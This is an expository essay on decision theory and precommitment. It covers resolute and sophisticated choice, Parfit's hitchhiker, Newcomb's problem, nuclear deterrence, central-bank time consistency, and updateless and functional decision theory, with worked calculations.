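| Resolute | Plays on and gambles | First | Separability: choose at each point as if the decision began there |

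McClennen's separability condition plays the same role as Hammond's consistency axiom. An agent who maximises expected utility can satisfy all three conditions, but an agent with Allais's preferences who cares only about the overall probabilities of the prizes has to give one up. McClennen gives up separability on practical grounds, because the resolute chooser gets the prospect she ranked highest without having to buy a precommitment device or settle for the way out.

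The same comparison applies to the agent who discounts the future. Suppose a device that makes her wait until day 11 costs \$20. If she is naive, she doesn't buy it and ends up with \$100. If she is sophisticated, she buys it and ends up with \$130. If she is resolute, she can wait by resolve alone, as Ulysses could, and ends up with \$150. McClennen therefore regards sophistication as second best.

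How good a replacement it is depends on what resoluteness involves, and McClennen's theory allows two readings. On the first, resoluteness is an inner commitment. The agent still prefers the \$100 on day 10, but she holds herself to her earlier resolution to wait. On the second, her earlier plan changes her preferences. She now prefers waiting because she planned to wait, although someone who first met the same two offers on day 10 would take the \$100. Lotito's account contains both. Her resolute chooser acts on his resolve when the plan calls for an option he likes less, but he also evaluates his options differently than he would if the decision had begun with them.

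Mark Machina's theory, which Lotito treats as substantially equivalent to McClennen's, fits the second reading better. Machina holds that a risk someone has run and survived has been "consumed" and is still relevant. At 12:05 his agent still counts the 66% chance of getting nothing as part of her prospect, so she is still comparing C with D and leaves the switch at X without a struggle. She would choose X even if she had never made a plan, but an agent who relies on an inner commitment needs to have made one.

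Both readings face a difficulty. If an inner commitment rules out reconsidering, it binds the agent mentally, and McClennen has shown only that the best device is the one that uses the fewest resources. If it allows reconsidering, the agent needs a reason to keep to it. An agent sensitive to the past has no contrary preference to overcome, but she now cares about more than the prizes still available, so Hammond's reply to resolute choosers applies to her.

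### Acting against a present preference

If resoluteness means inner commitment, it requires people to act against what they prefer at the time. Jon Elster thought this impossible. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates Elster's view with a modern Ulysses who walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. He wants dinner with Penelope and a good night's sleep, but knows that when his friends call him over he will prefer to drink with them. For Elster, preferring one thing to another means choosing it when offered both. On this view, deciding to walk past can't help Ulysses, so the rational course is to take a route that avoids the bar.

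Scott Shapiro gives decisions more power than Elster does. He holds that a genuine decision to go home removes the option of going into the bar, just as taking a detour would. Verbeek objects that anyone could then cure weakness of will by deciding. If Ulysses did go in, Shapiro would have to say that Ulysses had never really decided to go home, and so couldn't criticise him for failing to carry out his decision.

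Verbeek wants the decision to give Ulysses a reason that he can still ignore. He treats preferences as comparative judgements of value, which people can act against. Ulysses has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make outside the bar, where he has little time and can easily make a mistake, so he does well to decide earlier. When his friends call, he learns nothing he hadn't already taken into account, so he has no reason to reopen the question.

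This defence doesn't support sticking to every plan. Verbeek imagines Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys come to like them. Mark expects his preferences to change too, and has no reason to think that his judgement will be worse at 16, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life. For Verbeek, an expected error justifies commitment, but a change of preference alone doesn't.

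A common objection is that nobody can create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. John Broome avoids the problem by saying that once Ulysses has decided to go home, he must either go or give up his decision, but the decision adds no reason to go. Verbeek replies that some decisions do create reasons. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, and decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, but only because of her decision, since she could just as well have assigned heads to Jane and tails to Peter.

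The example shows that a decision can create a reason. But the mother also cares about fairness, and the agent waiting for \$150 may have no similar concern that would make her decision a reason to wait. The appeal to error also doesn't cover every case in which resolute choice was supposed to help. The Allais agent at 12:05 need not be rushed or confused. She knows that she has survived the first roll and exactly what each setting of the switch offers, so Verbeek's argument gives her no reason to distrust her preference for the \$2,400.

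*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma 2017) raises a more general objection. It describes someone deciding how many episodes of a television show to watch on a coffee break. Before the break, the viewer ranks one episode first, none second and two last. After the first episode, she prefers two to one, and one to none. Later she returns to her original ranking. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing, although at every moment she would rather have watched one episode than none.

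David Gauthier argued that an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. A policy of keeping resolutions seems to do better here than sophistication. Thoma asks by whose standard that policy is best. If the standard is the agent's current preferences, then after the first episode the best policy is one that lets her watch the second. Even if she wants to resist temptation on all future breaks, she can favour a policy that makes an exception for today.

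McClennen appealed instead to cooperation between the agent at different times, her "time slices". Each slice prefers one episode to none, so all of them gain if the later one does her part. But if the slices are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. Thoma compares the later slice to a farmer who comes back from a rest and finds that his neighbour, unasked, has harvested half his field. He may be ungrateful if he doesn't return the favour, but he needn't be failing to pursue his own ends. If the slices are one person, she has changed her mind, and there seems to be nothing left to cooperate about. Brian Hedden argues more generally that what a person rationally ought to do depends only on her attitudes at the time, so a past plan can't bind her merely because she made it.

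Thoma suspects that preferences are the wrong standard. A tempted person may still have the underlying desires that made her want to stop after one episode, and her preference for a second may misrepresent them. In that case it is rational for her to stop because stopping serves her desires, and no theory of resolute choice is needed to explain why. If her underlying desires have changed as well, the original objections still apply. Thoma allows an exception when a person's desires fit several rankings equally well. Sticking to one ranking can then save her from an outcome that is worse on all of them, such as a break with no television.

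The same dilemma applies to the agent on day 10. If the half weight she gives to tomorrow distorts what she cares about, she has an ordinary reason to wait, and a precommitment device would protect her from a mistake. If it reflects what she cares about, the device only imposes her earlier preference on her.

The Allais agent is harder to classify because her ranking of the gambles doesn't shift. She is right to leave the switch at X if a risk she has already survived should still count, and right to move it back otherwise. McClennen and Machina count such risks, while Hammond's axioms exclude them unless they are included among the consequences.

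### What people do

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tested which kind of chooser people resemble. They gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees, with prizes from £0 to £150. Some had the same structure as McClennen's. In one, a student could stop and take a gamble with a 25% chance of paying £31 and £1 otherwise. If she played on, she had a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

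The students also bid for each tree, after up to 15 minutes of practice with each set of four. In every group of five students, a random draw picked one tree, and the highest bidder for it paid the second-highest bid and kept her winnings from it. The bids helped show what students expected themselves to do, because a naive student values a tree as if she will follow her plan, while a sophisticated one allows for the choice she will actually make. Hey and Lotito then worked out which type best fitted each student's 24 choices and bids.

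| Best-fitting type | All 50 students | The 28 who clearly violated expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |

The second column of figures is more informative, since the three types behave alike if they maximise expected utility. Each label is only the most likely fit for that student, and people's answers in such experiments are noisy. Hey and Lotito hadn't expected so many resolute students, and suggest that the long practice periods gave the students time to settle on a strategy. The share of each type also varies with the task. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) had people divide a sum of money in two stages with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive.

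These results make it hard to maintain that people can't keep to a plan unaided. They don't settle whether the resolute students overcame a contrary preference or no longer had one, because they would have made the same choices either way. The results also suggest another answer to Strotz's puzzle about why people don't bind themselves more often. Only sophisticated choosers will do so, since naive choosers don't see the need and resolute choosers can keep to their plans without it. But these experiments involved risk, and people may be less resolute about temptations such as cigarettes.

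### When preferences are stable and coherent

An agent who discounts at a constant rate and maximises expected utility has no use for any of the devices in these cases. But an agent can want to precommit without having defective preferences. The hitchhiker's preferences can be stable and coherent, yet she would pay to bind herself before the driver decides whether to give her a lift. Yudkowsky has a causal decision theorist distinguish Ulysses and the Allais agent, who pay because they fear they will reverse themselves, from a player in McClennen's two-player game, who pays to influence what the other player does.

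The hitchhiker's stable preferences also change the case for resolute choice. Thoma objected to Gauthier that temptation changes the standard by which the agent judges her way of deliberating. She notes that this doesn't happen when two people with constant preferences need each other's help, because each can judge a policy of keeping promises by the same preferences throughout. The hitchhiker can do so too, and a policy of paying serves those preferences far better than a policy of walking away. But she still lacks a reason to apply the policy once she is at the cash machine.

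## Why does precommitment pay when others predict or respond to the agent?

Like the hitchhiker, a player in McClennen's two-player game can gain by binding herself even though her tastes never change. In the version Yudkowsky discusses, Row first plays D or No-D, and then Column plays U or No-U. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
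| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets one point more from U whatever Row does. Row expects her to play U, so he plays D, which gives him 2 instead of the 1 he would get from No-D. They get 2 each, although both would have preferred the outcome that gives one of them 4 and the other 3. Unlike a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who does better by defecting whatever the other does, Row would do best by playing No-D if he could rely on Column to play No-U. McClennen therefore traces Column's problem to her own disposition to maximise.

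Suppose that before Row moves, Column can pay 0.2 for a device that makes it impossible for her to play U. If she buys it, Row plays No-D, and Column gets 2.8 instead of 2. She would have paid anything up to 1. She buys the device to change Row's move. Her own preferences stay the same, since she would rather have 4 than 3 both before she buys it and when her turn comes.

The device has to make Column play No-U and make Row expect her to. If it worked in secret, Row would play D and Column would get 1, her worst payoff, minus the price. If she could convince Row without really binding herself, he would play No-D and she would take the 4. So real binding is useful to Column only if Row can tell it from a pretence. Row needn't be certain that she will play No-U. If he gives it probability $r$, No-D is worth $4r + (1-r)$ and D is worth $3r + 2(1-r)$, so he plays No-D whenever $r$ is above $1/2$.

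Yudkowsky points out that Column would do better to commit to playing No-U only if Row plays No-D. If Row misses the announcement and plays D, she can still answer with U and get 2. If he hears it, he has more reason to cooperate, because D now gets him 2 instead of 3.

### How accurate must the driver be?

The driver in the desert plays the role of Row and is good at detecting lies. If the driver is 99% accurate, the hitchhiker's expected value is −\$10,990 if she is disposed to pay the \$1,000 fare and −\$990,000 if she is disposed to refuse. Binding herself to pay is therefore worth up to \$979,010 to her, if the dollar amounts stand for utilities.

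Much lower accuracy would do. Let $p$ be the driver's chance of judging her correctly, whichever kind of passenger she is. If she would pay, her expected result is

$$-1{,}000\,p - 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p),$$

and if she would refuse, it is $-1{,}000{,}000\,p$. Paying is the better disposition when

$$p > \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.50025.$$

She has a reason to be a payer only if the driver predicts better than a coin toss, but very slightly better is enough because the fare is small compared with the value of her life. If the driver charged \$500,000, he would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

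*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online article on the case, argues that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. He might ask whether she has thought through what she will do in the city, and watch her expression as she answers. She only needs to value the resulting change in her chance of survival at more than \$1,000.

At the cash machine, an EDT agent refuses to pay, just as a CDT agent does. She already knows that she is safe, so she would learn nothing from having paid except that she was \$1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly tell the driver that she will pay, and both would gladly bind themselves if they could.

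### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds \$1,000, and an opaque box B. She may take both boxes or only box B. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put \$1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

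An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. She calculates that taking only box B is worth $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$ dollars and taking both is worth $1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 11{,}000$, so she takes only box B. A CDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed, just as she does the choice of a psychological twin. Taking both boxes then gives her \$1,000 more than taking only box B, so she takes both. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

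Suppose that, before the predictor makes her forecast, someone offers the CDT agent a device that binds her to take only box B. Using it will cause the predictor to expect that choice, and so probably to fill the box. This raises the agent's expected winnings from \$11,000 to \$990,000, so she would pay up to \$979,000 for the device. Once the predictor has left, the agent would pay nothing for it, and if she were already bound, she would pay up to \$1,000 to be released. She values money equally at both times, but binding herself affects the contents of the box only if she does it before the forecast. A causal decision theorist can therefore say that her preferences only appear to reverse.

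The EDT agent will take only box B anyway, so she has no use for the device. She would need it if she could see inside the box. In the *transparent* version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are see-through, and the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both full. If both boxes are full, the CDT agent takes both, as before, and so does the EDT agent, because she will get \$1,001,000 by taking both and only \$1,000,000 by leaving box A.

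*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains why seeing inside the box changes what EDT recommends. When the box is opaque, the agent's act is evidence about the rule she follows, and therefore about the forecast and the money. Once she has seen whether the money is there, she can learn nothing more about it from her act, so this evidence no longer affects her choice. CDT ignores the evidence in both versions because it treats the act as set from outside.

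The transparent version is the hitchhiker's problem in a different setting. If we subtract \$1,001,000 from each of its payoffs, leaving box A when both boxes are full yields −\$1,000, the hitchhiker's payoff for riding and paying. Taking both full boxes yields \$0, the payoff for riding and refusing to pay. Taking the \$1,000 when box B is empty yields −\$1,000,000, the payoff for staying in the desert.

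| Problem | CDT agent on the spot | EDT agent on the spot | What either would bind herself to beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Paying |
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Takes both boxes | Takes only box B | Taking only box B |
| Transparent version, both boxes full | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Taking only box B |

Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people's intuitions differ because the box problem draws attention to the money left behind, while the driver story draws attention to death in the desert. It also seems immoral to cheat someone who has saved your life, but not to outwit a predictor.

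An EDT agent who couldn't bind herself would pay for a blindfold instead. If she couldn't see into box B, taking only that box would again be evidence that it held a million dollars, so she would leave box A behind. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the predictor decides whether to fill box B based on what she would do if she saw it full.

### Correlation without a predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with one that has the same stakes but no predictor. An agent values smoking at \$1,000 and would lose the equivalent of \$1,000,000 by getting a fatal cancer. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause the cancer. An arterial lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get the cancer more often. A CDT agent would refuse a device that stopped her from smoking, because she would lose the pleasure and the lesion would be unaffected. She would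 gladly accept a device that made her leave box A behind in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor can take account of that commitment.

A correlation can make binding useful to an EDT agent, though, even when nobody predicts or responds to her. In Yudkowsky's example, an experimenter gives each volunteer one of two sodas at random. One soda produces an unnoticed desire for chocolate ice cream, and those who drink it will later receive \$1,000,000. The other produces a desire for vanilla, and those who drink it will receive nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra \$1,000. Among earlier volunteers, 90% of those who ate each flavor had drunk the soda that produces a desire for it.

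When the ice cream arrives, the EDT agent values chocolate at \$900,000 and vanilla at $100{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$ dollars, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, she would rather bind herself to vanilla. A choice made that early is no evidence about which soda she will get, so binding herself to vanilla is worth \$501,000, compared with \$500,000 for chocolate. She would pay up to \$1,000 for a device that binds her to vanilla, though it would change only which ice cream she eats, and a CDT agent would eat vanilla without it.

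### Threats

Deterrence raises the hitchhiker's problem with a threat in place of a promise. *Gauthier on Deterrence* describes two nations with nuclear weapons. B would like to attack A without suffering retaliation, and A wants above all to avoid being attacked. A announces that she will retaliate if attacked, hoping to make B think retaliation more likely. But once B has attacked, retaliation can no longer prevent the attack, and it may make things worse for A.

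Suppose that B would gain 10 from an attack if A didn't retaliate, and lose 50 if she did. A would lose 100 from an attack, and another 10 by retaliating. If B thinks A would retaliate with probability $r$, he attacks when $10(1-r) > 50r$, that is, when $r$ is below $1/6$. If A is a step-by-step maximiser and B knows it, he puts $r$ at 0 and attacks, and she loses 100. If A installed a machine that B knew would retaliate one time in five, he wouldn't attack. A would still regard retaliation as a waste, as she did before installing the machine.

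*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) lists three odd conclusions that Thomas Schelling drew from cases like this. Someone trying to deter another may gain by being irrational, by having fewer options or by lacking relevant information. $r$ rises, giving B more reason to hold back, if A is too angry to weigh the consequences of retaliating, can't switch her machine off, or doesn't know how much retaliation would hurt her.

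Kavka's own case concerns a defender who thinks retaliation would be morally wrong. The defender, nation N, believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will keep a rival from attacking, and it fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. N also recognises that retaliating after the rival had destroyed it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to wipe out humanity. Kavka argues that it can be right for N to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong.

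That conflicts with the principle, which seems obvious, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks Aquinas, Kant and Sidgwick all accepted this principle, at least implicitly. A man who plans to kill his neighbour at the next insult is bad even if the neighbour never insults him again. Kavka replies that we can usually judge an intention by the intended act because the intention has no other important effects. But a deterrent intention has other important effects, which he calls "autonomous effects". It changes what the rival does, and if it succeeds, N never has to retaliate. N can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

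But Kavka argues that N can't form the intention to retaliate if it is both rational and morally good. N has conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If it doesn't treat them as conclusive, it isn't good, and if it does but is still disposed to retaliate, it isn't rational. N could pledge to itself that it will strike back, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. To intend something rationally, one must be disposed to do it because of the reasons one sees for doing it, and N's reasons are all for having the intention, not for retaliating. People sometimes intend things for no reason, but he thinks this is irrational when there are strong reasons against it.

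If Kavka is right, the hitchhiker can't save herself merely by deciding in the desert to pay. Her desire to survive gives her an excellent reason to want to intend to pay, but she doesn't see it as a reason to hand over the money once she is safe. She needs a device that will make her pay, or a different way of deciding what to do in the city.

Bluffing would avoid the difficulty, as it would for Column. Kavka grants that bluffing will usually be promising, since deterrence depends only on what the wrongdoer believes. He also expects few real cases to meet all his conditions. But he notes that writers on nuclear strategy often say deterrence works only if the defending nation really means to retaliate.

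### The central bank

A government can face the same problem with its own citizens. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, assume that everyone agrees on a fixed social objective and that policymakers know the size and timing of their policies' effects. Even then, a government that always does what is best given the current situation can do worse than if it followed a rule.

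One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government has to build the dams. If they had expected it to refuse, they would have stayed away. Patents raise a similar problem. Once someone has invented a product, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

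Kydland and Prescott put the general point in a model with two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ people's decisions, and $S$ the social objective. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Their second depends on everything so far: $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. When the second period comes, $x_1$ is past, and a government that does the best it can from there chooses $\pi_2$ so that

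$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

The best plan, judged at the outset, satisfies a different condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

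The added term measures how people's expectation of the later policy affects what they do in the first period. In the flood plain example, it measures how the government's readiness to build dams encourages people to build houses. A government that chooses policy one period at a time drops this term in the second period, because it can no longer influence decisions people have already made.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each date, given what people have already done and that the government will choose in the same way later. Their consistent government is therefore a sophisticated chooser. Robert Pollak had applied this method of planning to successive generations with different preferences. Kydland and Prescott show that it can fall short even when the objective never changes. They attribute this to economic planning being "a game against rational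 economic agents", not a game against nature. They deny that the policymaker is short-sighted, since it takes account of the whole future.

Their main application is to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate $u^*$ only when inflation $x$ is higher than the public expected:

$$u = \lambda(x^e - x) + u^*.$$

Suppose that the natural rate is 5% and that $\lambda$ is $1/2$, so each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The central bank wants to minimize $u + x^2/16$. Whatever the public expects, the bank does best by choosing 4% inflation. The public understands this and expects 4%, so unemployment stays at 5% and the bank's loss is $5 + 1 = 6$. If the bank had to keep inflation at zero and the public knew it, unemployment would still be 5%, but the loss would be 5.

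Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982), in *Rational expectations of government policy*, applied Newcomb's problem to this situation. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of rational expectations a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem. The public is the predictor. With the numbers above, the bank's four possible outcomes correspond to those of Newcomb's chooser and to Column's.

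| Rank | Newcomb's chooser | Central bank | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Takes both, box B full: \$1,001,000 | 4% inflation, public expected 0%: loss of 4 | Plays U against No-D: 4 |
| Second | Takes only box B, full: \$1,000,000 | 0% inflation, public expected 0%: loss of 5 | Plays No-U against No-D: 3 |
| Third | Takes both, box B empty: \$1,000 | 4% inflation, public expected 4%: loss of 6 | Plays U against D: 2 |
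| Worst | Takes only box B, empty: \$0 | 0% inflation, public expected 4%: loss of 7 | Plays No-U against D: 1 |

In each case, the chooser's best act is the same whatever the other party has done. If the other party foresees that act, the chooser gets her third-ranked outcome. She can get her second-ranked outcome if she is able to commit visibly to a different act beforehand.

The public is a less mysterious predictor than the one in Newcomb's problem. Its members have their own interests, and they need only understand what the bank wants. They don't have to forecast policy perfectly, since Kydland and Prescott say that partial predictability is enough for their argument. In the numerical example, a bank bound to zero inflation does better than a free one if the public foresees more than half of the 4% inflation that the free bank would choose.

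The usual remedy is to bind the policymaker with a rule, such as a law against building on the flood plain, a fixed term for patents or a requirement to keep prices stable. The blog post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* treats Newcomb's problem the same way. It argues that one should commit beforehand to taking one box if possible, but that once the choice arrives one should take both. An article on Econlib, an economics website, likens a central bank that has overshot a 2% inflation target to a chooser tempted to disregard the past and take both boxes.

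### What the separability proof leaves out

The last assumption of the separability proof fails in all these cases. When others predict or respond to the agent, the value of a plan becomes

$$V(s) = \sum_i P_s(E_i)\, V_{i,s}(s_i),$$

where the subscript $s$ marks what now depends on the whole plan. Unlike the hitchhiker, whose plan affects her chance of reaching the city, the chooser in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem will face two boxes whatever her plan is, but her plan affects how much box B is likely to hold.

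The same formula gives the gain from commitment for promises, boxes and threats. Suppose the agent can commit to an act that would leave her worse off by $c$. Let $G$ be the value to her of good treatment by the other party, such as a rescue, a full box or peace. Let $r_1$ be her chance of good treatment if she is committed to the act and $r_0$ her chance if she isn't. Commitment gains her $(r_1 - r_0)G$, minus $c$ times the chance that she will have to perform the act. For the threat, suppose that A's machine is certain to retaliate and that B attacks anyway one time in a hundred.

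| Case | When she has to perform the costly act | Gain from commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, transparent boxes | Only if the other party treats her well | $(r_1-r_0)G - r_1c = 979{,}010$ |
| Opaque box | Always | $(r_1-r_0)G - c = 979{,}000$ |
| Nuclear threat | Only if the other party treats her badly | $(r_1-r_0)G - (1-r_1)c = 98.9$ |

An agent who makes a good promise should therefore expect to keep it, while one who makes an effective threat will rarely have to carry it out. In every row, the gain comes from the difference between $r_1$ and $r_0$. A CDT agent will give something up to commit only while committing can still cause that difference, so she has to do it before the driver reads her face, the predictor fills the box or B decides whether to attack.

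## How would a decision procedure do without precommitment?

A CDT agent in the desert has to bind herself before the driver reads her face. To do without binding, she would need a decision procedure that led her to pay at the cash machine, when the driver can do nothing more for her. Yudkowsky was asking for such a procedure when he wrote that it is better not to need resoluteness, and he proposed one called *timeless decision theory*. Wei Dai published another, now called *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in August 2009. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented *functional decision theory* (FDT) and wrote that FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act".

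### Choosing an output

These theories treat deciding as a calculation. Given the same beliefs, goals and observations, a decision procedure returns the same answer wherever it runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function.

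A predictor's forecast depends on the agent's procedure in this way because the predictor has an accurate model of it. The lesion that makes people love smoking involves no such model, so it only correlates with what they do. An FDT agent therefore leaves box A behind in Newcomb's problem, but smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

For each possible output, Yudkowsky's timeless procedure calculates how good the world would be if the computation returned that output everywhere it runs, both in the agent and elsewhere. It then returns the output with the best result. In Newcomb's problem, if the computation returned "take only box B", the agent would take only box B and the predictor would have forecast that choice.

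*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program $S$ that receives an input $X$, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output $Y$. The world is a larger program that runs $S$ as a subroutine. If $S$ returns $Y$ on input $X$, then every part of the world that runs $S$, or a logically equivalent program, on $X$ also gets $Y$. The agent picks the output that makes the world run the way the agent likes best. If it doesn't know which program the world is, it averages over the candidates.

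Dai's agent never revises the probabilities of these candidates, but it can still use what it observes. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn of five red and five white ones, and the agent states a probability that each will be red. The closer its probabilities are to the truth, the higher its score. After two red balls, the output with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is $3/8$, the same answer an updating agent would give. Orders that begin with a white ball never produce the input "red, red", so they add the same amount to the value of every answer to that input and don't affect which answer is best.

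### The rules in symbols

An EDT agent that has observed $o$ chooses the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid O = o,\; A = a\,],$$

its expected utility given both the observation and the act. As *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki page, explains, Dai's first rule drops the observation from what the agent takes as given. If $S(o)$ stands for the procedure's output when it observes $o$, we can write the new quantity as

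$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid S(o) = a\,].$$

The observation still determines which output the agent is choosing, but it no longer rules out any worlds. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, spells the rule out in Dai's terms:

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E).$$

Each $E$ is one complete way the candidate worlds might run, and $U(E)$ is its utility. $M(X, Y, E)$ is the probability that they would run that way if the procedure returned $Y$ on input $X$.

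An agent following the first rule can do worse because it doubts what it would choose in other circumstances. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and asks it to choose between \$10 and \$20. She also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent gives probability $q$ to its choosing \$20 on tails, whatever it chooses on heads. Choosing \$20 is then worth $20q$ and choosing \$10 is worth $10(1-q)$, so the agent chooses \$10 if $q$ is below $1/3$. If it has the same doubts about heads when the coin lands tails, it will choose \$10 then too, and its doubts will prove correct.

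Dai's later rule avoids this by choosing a whole plan $f$, which assigns an output to every input:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E).$$

The agent finds the best plan $f^*$ and takes the action that $f^*$ assigns to the input it has received. Asking for \$20 whatever the input is worth \$20, asking for \$10 whatever the input is worth \$10, and the two plans that ask for different amounts on different inputs are worth nothing, so the agent asks for \$20.

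Yudkowsky and Soares start from CDT instead. A CDT agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U \mid O=o,\, do(A=a)]$, where $do$ changes the act and whatever the act causes. An FDT agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(o) = a)\,].$$

An agent using functional decision theory imagines changing the output of its own decision function on input $o$, along with everything that depends on that output. It needs a graph of those dependencies, much as an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) needs a graph of causes. When it observes something new, it considers the output for that observation, without ruling out the worlds in which it would have observed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that picks a whole plan, as Dai's later rule does, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

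### At the cash machine

The hitchhiker has reached the city and sees that she is safe. An EDT or CDT agent takes her safety as given, so she refuses to pay. An FDT agent considers what her function returns on the input "safe in the city". If it returns "pay", the driver probably foresaw this and gave her a lift. If it returns "refuse", he probably foresaw that and drove off. Her calculation still includes the worlds in which the driver left her behind, so the two outputs are worth −\$10,990 and −\$990,000, just as the two plans were in the desert, and she pays. Dai's later rule leads to the same comparison. An agent left in the desert has nothing to decide, so a plan need only specify what to do in the city.

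She knows that she can still keep the money and that keeping it wouldn't put her back in the desert. But the procedure never compares paying with not paying while holding her safety fixed. It also removes the difficulty Kavka saw in intending to do something one will have conclusive reasons not to do. If she is right to decide this way, she can sincerely tell the driver that she will pay, because she expects to have sufficient reason to pay when the time comes.

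When the boxes are transparent, the agent has more to plan for, since she may see box B full or empty. The predictor forecasts with 99% accuracy what she would do if she saw it full.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B if full, both if empty | 0.99 × \$1,000,000 + 0.01 × \$1,000 | \$990,010 |
| Only box B either way | 0.99 × \$1,000,000 + 0.01 × \$0 | \$990,000 |
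| Both either way | 0.01 × \$1,001,000 + 0.99 × \$1,000 | \$11,000 |
| Both if full, only box B if empty | 0.01 × \$1,001,000 + 0.99 × \$0 | \$10,010 |

A plan-choosing agent adopts the first plan. If she sees a million dollars in box B, she leaves the \$1,000 behind.

The FDT agent reaches this result by considering one output at a time. Suppose she sees both boxes full, and let $q$ be the probability that she would take both if box B were empty. Taking only box B is then worth $990{,}000 + 10q$ dollars and taking both is worth $10{,}010 + 990q$, so she prefers to take only box B whatever $q$ is. When she imagines taking both, box B is probably empty in the world she imagines, although she can see the money in it. Schwarz thinks she should take both, but agrees that almost everyone who takes only one box ends up with a million dollars.

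### Threats, exercise and the absent-minded driver

The same calculation covers other problems in which a CDT agent would want to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent \$1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her \$1,000. Since she would suffer too, she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, so they are good targets, and both would pay beforehand for a device that made them refuse. An FDT agent refuses without such a device. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from nine in every 10,000 agents who would refuse, a disposition to refuse costs \$900 on average, compared with \$1,000 for a disposition to pay. The FDT agent therefore refuses even once the program is running, when refusing will cost her the full \$1,000,000.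 She would pay if such mistakes happened more than once in a thousand cases.

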